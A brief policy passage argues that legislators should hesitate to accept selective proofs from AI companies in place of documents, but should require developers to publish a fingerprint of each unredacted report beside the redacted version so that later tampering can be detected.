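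Legislators should be slow to let companies submit proofs instead of documents, because the companies would choose which claims to prove. They have much less reason to delay requiring every developer to publish a fingerprint of its unredacted report alongside the redacted one. This would cost almost nothing, reveal no secrets, and make later tampering easy to detect.
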